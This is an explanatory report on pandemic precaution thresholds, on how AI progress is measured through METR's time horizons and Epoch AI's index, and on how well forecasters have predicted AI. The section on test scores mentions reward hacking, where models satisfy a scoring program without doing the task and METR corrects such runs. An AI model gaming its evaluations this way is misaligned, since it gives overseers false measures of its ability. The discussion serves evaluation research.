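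How much a bad forecast matters depends on the precaution. At a forecast of 3%, the minister should still buy masks and test kits, because the threshold for those was 2%. But a lockdown with a threshold of 40% would be justified at 50% and not at 3%. Alexander wrote that for people who handle uncertainty well, exact predictions become "almost superfluous". That is nearly true for cheap precautions but false for expensive ones. Britain's advisers needed better numbers in the second week of March, when they did not know how far the virus had spread.

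Alexander also suggested that the outsiders who raised the alarm gave a pandemic no higher odds than the experts did, and only reacted better to those odds. He cited no probabilities from the outsiders to support this. Some specialists who warned in January clearly thought global spread was likely, so their alarm came from their forecast as well as from how they made decisions.

### The cost of false alarms

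The rule can also lead to too many alarms. Someone who warns whenever the chance of disaster is 10%, and is right about the odds, will see nothing happen nine times out of ten. The UnHerd writer thought this was the main reason journalists and officials kept quiet, because they have bosses to please and reputations to protect.

A false alarm can hurt the forecaster's reputation and also make people less likely to listen to later warnings. If every false alarm made a tenth of the remaining audience stop listening, only 39% would still be listening after nine of them (0.9⁹). The tenth alarm would do much less good than the rule assumes, so a forecaster should count lost attention as part of C. How quickly people really lose trust is uncertain. False reassurance also damages trust, as the anger at newspapers and health agencies in the spring of 2020 showed.

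Putting a number on a warning helps. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a pandemic and none comes, they can point to ten such warnings and show that one came true, whereas a flat prediction of a pandemic would be wrong. The UnHerd writer resolved to give numbers, and gave a 65% chance that Britain would have fewer than 50,000 confirmed deaths by April 2021. Britain passed 50,000 before the end of 2020, but because he had given a number, readers could see that he had been wrong.

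Drastic measures are harder to defend when a severe pandemic is unlikely. Hallett listed harms from the British lockdowns, including interrupted childhoods, delayed diagnoses of other illnesses, deeper inequalities and worse mental health. Seven of the eight emergencies that WHO declared between 2009 and 2025 did not turn into severe pandemics. A country that had locked down for each of those seven would have done great harm without preventing a severe pandemic.

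Alexander's rule does not require that, but he was quick to move from easy measures to disruptive ones. He thought a 10% or 20% chance of averting catastrophe would justify quarantine and social distancing. That depends on how long the measures last and how much they prevent, and he estimated neither.

A government can limit both kinds of loss by taking stronger measures as the risk rises. It can order tests and train contact tracers when the chance of a pandemic is a few per cent, limit large gatherings when it finds local spread, and impose a general lockdown only if those steps fail. The cheap early steps also make a lockdown less likely. South Korea had tests and tracers ready in February 2020 and went through the year without a national stay-at-home order.

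## How AI progress is measured, and how to tell a change of pace from noise

South Korea could step up its response in 2020 because it could count its cases. AI progress has no natural unit like a case or a death, so people who watch it rely mostly on two measures. One is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the other is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI. Both have risen faster since 2024. In the autumn of 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether AI progress had sped up again, and why.

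### What grows, and what drives it

AI companies build more capable models mostly by using more computing power and finding better algorithms for training and running them. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. The two gains multiply, so a company that also used four times as much computing power as the year before would get the effect of using 24 times as much.

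Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and that of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. For example, if Anthropic starts with a fifth of the revenue and grows tenfold a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Worldwide COVID-19 cases also grew faster in March 2020 for the same reason, as countries outside China came to dominate the count.

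Revenue from AI doesn't yet cover the cost of the chips and data centres. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, acknowledged this and called the spending a bet on machines that improve themselves, according to The Next Web. He also warned of a possible "air pocket". Epoch AI was more confident about supply. In a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, it extended the trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and judged that companies could probably overcome the bottlenecks.

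An epidemic grows without anyone funding it, because infected people infect others without meaning to, at a speed that depends on the virus and on how often people meet. AI progress has no counterpart to the generation interval. Computing power grows because companies buy it, and algorithms improve because researchers find better ones. The trend could stall if investors lost patience, or jump if a new method worked, so a doubling time measured over the past two years may not hold for the next two.

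Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, would be closer to contagion because each advance would help produce the next. In May 2026, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that systems were not yet improving on their own but that development was clearly accelerating.

Measuring how much AI already contributes is hard. Companies can ask their staff, but METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. Timing people at work has also become harder because, as METR (2026) noted in a progress report, many developers now run several AI agents (models that work through a task step by step using software tools) at once.

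Counting lines of code has a different problem. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a large increase in code need not mean an equal increase in research progress, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. The simplest version of the argument is a formula for work that has one part AI can speed up and another it can't:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of the time that researchers used to spend on coding, and k is how many times faster coding has become. If coding took half their time and is now eight times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double it. Researchers can partly escape this limit by choosing projects that need more code, but the extra projects are probably less valuable than the ones they would have picked first.

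### How METR times a task

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are hard to relate to real work. Their chart of time horizons became one of the best known in AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

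A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's time, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

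These people have never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is one a new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the code would be quicker, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too long. But leaving out failed attempts makes the estimates shorter, since the people who gave up might have needed far longer.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. After adjusting the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, METR runs the model six times on each test task. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. A simple form of that curve is

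P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β (beta) controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half. With a horizon of five hours and a β of 1, the model would succeed on a third of ten-hour tasks and on 80% of tasks that take 75 minutes. Its 80% horizon would therefore be a quarter of its 50% horizon. The curve is logistic, like the one for growth that levels off, but here it runs along the length of the task and has nothing to do with change over time.

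The curve also doesn't show how much a model's results vary among tasks of similar length. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The doubling times

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its estimates with more tasks and new testing software, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. By then the answer depended on the starting year and the set of tasks:

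| Tasks | Models released since | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 | 196 | 162–223 |
| Original | 2023 | 165 | 129–211 |
| Original | 2024 | 109 | not given |
| Revised | 2023 | 131 | 107–161 |
| Revised | 2024 | 89 | not given |

With either set of tasks, growth looks faster when the starting year is later. Acceleration would produce this pattern, but the last rows are also based on the fewest models.

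Changing the tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Higher recent estimates and lower early ones made the trend steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. In any measure of AI, a change in what is on the test can look like a change of pace.

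The interval for a single model is much wider than the interval for the trend. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours), with a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives 4.9 hours for the same model, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. It puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, which had hardly changed since January.

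### When models outgrow the test

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. The revised set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

Because there are few long tasks, estimates of the horizon are imprecise, and the imprecision grows quickly as models improve. If a model attempts 31 different ten-hour tasks and completes about half, its true success rate is probably between 33% and 67%. With a β of 1 in METR's curve, that puts the horizon between 5 and 20 hours. If a better model completes 28 of the 31, its true rate is probably between 75% and 97%, and the horizon could be anywhere from 30 to nearly 300 hours. At that level, a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate greatly. If a model completed every task, the results would give only a lower limit on its horizon.

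When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few tasks left that the best models failed. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

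That was still the latest entry on the page in early October, so the chart was months behind the models. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that it does not test every model. Anyone who thought the chart showed current AI in September made the same mistake as people who thought February's case counts showed current infections.

On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart and says that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

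### Models that testers set up badly

A test can also understate a model's ability when its score isn't close to the maximum. A model may score badly because the testers wrote poor instructions, left out a useful tool, or cut it off before it had finished. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and testers have to relearn how to do it for each new model.

When METR moved from its own testing software to another package, the change of scaffold affected the scores of at least some models. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. The change for Sonnet 4.5 was within the noise, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

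Scores can also be too high. Some models find ways to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs, has people check them, and corrects the scores.

If testers missed the same share of every model's ability, the measured horizon would be too low but its doubling time would be right, just as case counts give the right doubling time for an epidemic when testing finds a constant share of infections. If the share changes, the measured doubling time can be wrong too. Models released just after a testing group improves its scaffold will seem to have jumped ahead, and models too new for anyone to have learned how to use them will seem to have stalled.

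### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks, so it doesn't rely on any single set of tasks. No model has been tested on all of them, so the method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using the models tested on several benchmarks to link them. If the same models do worse on benchmark B than on A, B is harder, and a new model tested only on B can still be placed on the same scale as an old one tested only on A. Once models master an easy benchmark, harder ones can still distinguish between them, so the index can keep tracking progress as long as people keep writing harder tests.

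The index tracks the best score at each date. According to Epoch AI, it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90% increase in pace. Epoch AI also found a 40% increase in the pace of METR's time horizon, which it dated to October 2024. The newest figure for the index, from the website Tech Jack Solutions, is about 15.5 points a year as of May 2026.

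Epoch AI thinks the timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct result. This training works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on abilities that are harder to check.

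The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, but the two measure much the same progress. A doubling every seven months is 1.7 doublings a year, so an index gain of 8 points a year is nearly 5 points per doubling. A doubling every 129 days is 2.8 doublings a year, so a gain of 15.5 points a year is about 5.5 points per doubling. Some forecasters use such a conversion to estimate time horizons for models that METR can't measure.

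So "exponential" describes the choice of scale as much as it describes AI. Lewis, the biosecurity researcher who commented on forecasts of COVID-19, argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI has no good scale at all. Lewis points out that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether going from 150 to 155 on an index is the same improvement as going from 100 to 105. If it isn't, claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down depend on which scale is used.

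This is a strong objection to claims about gradual acceleration, since stretching the scale can turn a gentle upward curve into a straight line. It is weaker against a sudden change of slope. If the pace of progress suddenly doubles, the graph has a corner, and smoothly stretching the scale bends the lines on either side but doesn't remove the corner. A corner could still come from an abrupt change in the measure itself, such as a new set of tasks, so it helps to find one in several measures at about the same date.

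### One growth rate or two

The usual test for a change of pace compares two descriptions of the same data. Let y be the index score, or the logarithm of the time horizon, and t the date. The descriptions are

one rate: y = a + b × t

two rates: y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

where τ (tau) is the date of the break. Before τ the last term is zero and y rises by b a year. Afterwards it rises by b + c. If the best estimate of c is large compared with its own uncertainty, usually more than about twice the standard error, the data favour a break.

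The second description always fits at least as well as the first because it has more room to adjust. Statisticians therefore test whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain, and the usual test assumes that the analyst chose τ before looking at the data.

In practice people usually notice a bend first and then test it. Suppose an analyst tries ten break dates on data with no break, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nearby dates give similar answers, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%. Picking the starting year of a trend after seeing the chart also raises the risk of a false positive, which is a reason to be careful with METR's 89-day figure.

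An analyst can correct for this by generating thousands of artificial data sets with no break, finding the most convincing bend in each, and counting how often it looks at least as convincing as the one in the real data. Epoch AI has also done the reverse, adding accelerations to simulated data to check that its index would show them. The simplest protection is to announce the date of the suspected break and then test it against models released later.

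The 2024 break holds up well by these standards. Three of the four measures Epoch AI tested showed accelerating growth, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The measures aren't independent, because they score many of the same models. But a known change in training methods came at about the same time as the break, and the faster pace continued in models released after Epoch AI had described it. The size of the break is less certain. Epoch AI cautions that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and if those early scores were too high, the old trend would look too flat and the acceleration too large.

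### Why a real change takes months to show

Suppose the longest time horizon stands at five hours and has been doubling every seven months, and that it now begins to double every four. After t months the faster trend is ahead by a factor of

2^(t/4) / 2^(t/7) = 2^(3t/28)

which reaches 2 when t is 28/3, or a little over nine months.

| Months after the change | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
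|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 hours | 8.4 hours | 1.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 hours | 14.1 hours | 1.6 |
| 9 | 12.2 hours | 23.8 hours | 2.0 |
| 12 | 16.4 hours | 40 hours | 2.4 |
| 18 | 29.7 hours | 113 hours | 3.8 |

The range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from roughly half the estimate to about twice the estimate. With that much uncertainty, one new model's result isn't enough to tell the two trends apart until about nine months after they split. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, and the trends take 23 months to differ by that much. Smaller changes in pace also take longer to detect. METR's doubling time is 196 days for the whole period and 131 days for the years since 2023, and trends at those two rates differ by a factor of two only after 13 months.

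Nine months is a rough guide, because several new models together provide more evidence than one. METR's ranges also allow for how results might differ on an entirely new set of tasks. Two models tested on the same tasks share much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks, so the comparison between them is more precise than either figure alone. But testing more models doesn't average out errors in the long tasks, and those errors mostly affect the newest models, where a change of pace would show up.

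Epidemiologists could detect a change of pace sooner than people watching AI can. Two epidemics of equal size, one doubling every three days and the other every five, differ twofold after 7.5 days, so an analyst with decent data could spot the change within two weeks. Someone watching AI may have to wait most of a year, and the models will have improved several-fold by then.

### The conflicting evidence of autumn 2026

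The largest claim of a new acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's analysis had already found faster progress in that earlier period than before it, so this would be a second acceleration.

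The 95% interval for the 1.9 was 1.5 to 2.8, which seems to rule out no change in pace. But that interval doesn't include uncertainty about METR's choice of method. When METR varied the method, its estimates ran from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

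METR was very unsure but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

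In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the company, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

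Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI help might be a major factor and still only keep the pace steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models. Still, the October report deserves more weight on the question of pace, because it rests on a measured trend while the November report rests on an executive's description.

OpenAI's position was closer to Google's October report. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. But the company expected overall progress to increase more slowly than coding speed and the number of experiments, because research has many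 other bottlenecks.

METR's update of 20 November found that models were weaker at open-ended work than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure ability at one date, and nobody had a long series of such tests to show how fast judgement was improving.

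The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure that pace with company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using figures from the follow-up that OpenAI published on 18 November, he compared time horizons inside Google and OpenAI with those that people infer from Epoch AI's index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam put this at 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which works out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. When he compared the same models on both sides, the gaps fell to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

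An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear request. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of 75 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, its 80% horizon would drop to 19 minutes, and at 20% it would have no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument, and they could account for a good part of the gap.

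They can't so easily explain his other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon without changing its growth rate. OpenAI says its staff gave the agents harder work as the agents improved. If so, that would hide some of the growth. The comparison also covers only four months, which is too short to establish a trend by the arithmetic above.

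The next year of scores should help settle whether the whole industry has sped up. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, Epoch AI's index would rise by about 22 points a year instead of 15.5. The May 2026 figure couldn't show such a speedup because it averaged over two years, only seven months of which came after October 2025. Epoch AI's range for one leading model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ran from 2.5 points below its score to 4.4 above. A gap that widens by six points a year would exceed either margin in eight or nine months, unless the benchmarks saturate first.

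## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

People have made dated forecasts about AI for more than a decade, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were. Since 2022, most forecasts of AI's test scores have been too low. Many of the best-known forecasts about jobs and daily life have overestimated the change or come true late.

### Dates from AI researchers

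In the oldest surveys, experts estimated when machines would match people at nearly everything. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they have changed a lot. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the experts' median estimate was an even chance of such machines arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the date moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions hardly changed between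 surveys, so new wording can't explain the jump.

Wording matters a great deal within a survey, though. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour, the median date was more than 69 years later than for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. Such machines could presumably do every job, so few of the researchers can have had a settled date in mind.

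The same review describes a "moving horizon", in which forecasters tend to place general AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this is thin, and recent forecasts don't fit it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 (33 years away) to 2033 in June 2025 (eight years away).

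Forecasters who have used all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Anyone who expects to shorten their AI timeline next year should shorten it now. One large revision proves little, but several in the same direction suggest that forecasters are responding to news too slowly, as Metaculus users did with COVID-19 deaths in early 2020.

### The 2022 tournament

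In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to forecast better, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them asked about AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

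| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same improvement in language models led to all four results. If they count as a single event, it was two to four times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives a factor of about 65, but that overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

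The experts had no such advantage elsewhere, and over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

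The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Enthusiasm for their own subject may explain some of their lead on AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. Many questions were easy for these rules, since some concerned unlikely events that didn't happen and others concerned quantities that change slowly.

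The institute found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so readers can't use this record to decide whose fears about AI to believe. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

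### Forecasts for 2025

A group that followed AI closely did much better over a single year. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

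| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
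| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters were nearly exact on two of the tests and far too low on the third, Cybench. Many of those who explained their low Cybench forecasts had guessed from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in past scores.

The median revenue forecast was too low, partly because it relied on old data. It implied 3.4-fold growth from a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' actual total was about $6.4 billion, and 3.4-fold growth from there would have given $22 billion. The old data therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

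The same people gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many of them hadn't expected the models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

### The expert panel

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, began with 339 experts. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks.

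The survey's eighth wave, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked forecasters to predict METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate at the end of 2026. It was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

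The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months, which is what METR first reported. With the more recent doubling time of 129 days, the forecast would have been 5.9 hours.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Even if it grew by the same number of minutes every month, it would get there in September 2028, well before the experts' median date. Some experts may have expected progress to slow, or doubted that METR could keep measuring it, but many probably never worked out the growth rate their two answers implied.

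In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, their median year for it is 2050. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance that this happens by 2050.

Questions that the panel settles by its own later vote are easy to misread. A critic writing as titotal showed that the Forecasting Research Institute had misread one in reporting a headline figure of 23% for "rapid progress", which came from asking experts to predict the panel's judgement. The institute revised its report, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

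Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect long time horizons sooner than experts do. The next two waves covered the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and possible gains in health and wealth, and most of those forecasts won't be scored for years.

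### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

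His own forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

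Todd blames two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misjudged what a given rise in a test score means. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and much bigger than one from 10% to 12%.

This is clearer in terms of odds, meaning problems solved divided by problems missed. The odds roughly double when a score rises from 2% to 4%, or from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, they doubled four times when OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% in December 2024. They doubled only once more by the end of 2025, then doubled about four and a half times in the next nine months. Todd made his forecast during the slow stretch.

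Some forecasters anticipated the progress on FrontierMath. The AI Digest group had already expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In July 2025, a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, implied a 57% chance that a model would reach 80% by the end of 2026.

AI's progress in research mathematics surprised forecasters more than its results on any test. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025 the panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that is 4% a year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the equations that describe how fluids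 flow.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster on the panel began by noting that mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One solution in 25 years suggests about a 4% chance each year that someone will solve another. That is a sensible base rate for human mathematicians, but it isn't evidence of how likely AI is to solve one.

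Metaculus users came closer on a related question. In November 2025, the crowd on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%. Another crowd, on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), put the date much later, with a median of December 2035, but that question had only 17 forecasters. It also requires a journal to publish the proof, so a forecast could be right about AI and still miss because of how journals handle the proof.

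In late 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026 the institute had found that several models had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison dated from 2024.

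A contest between human forecasters and AI systems is stronger evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points, so Cowen's guess was much the better one.

### Forecasts that ran too high

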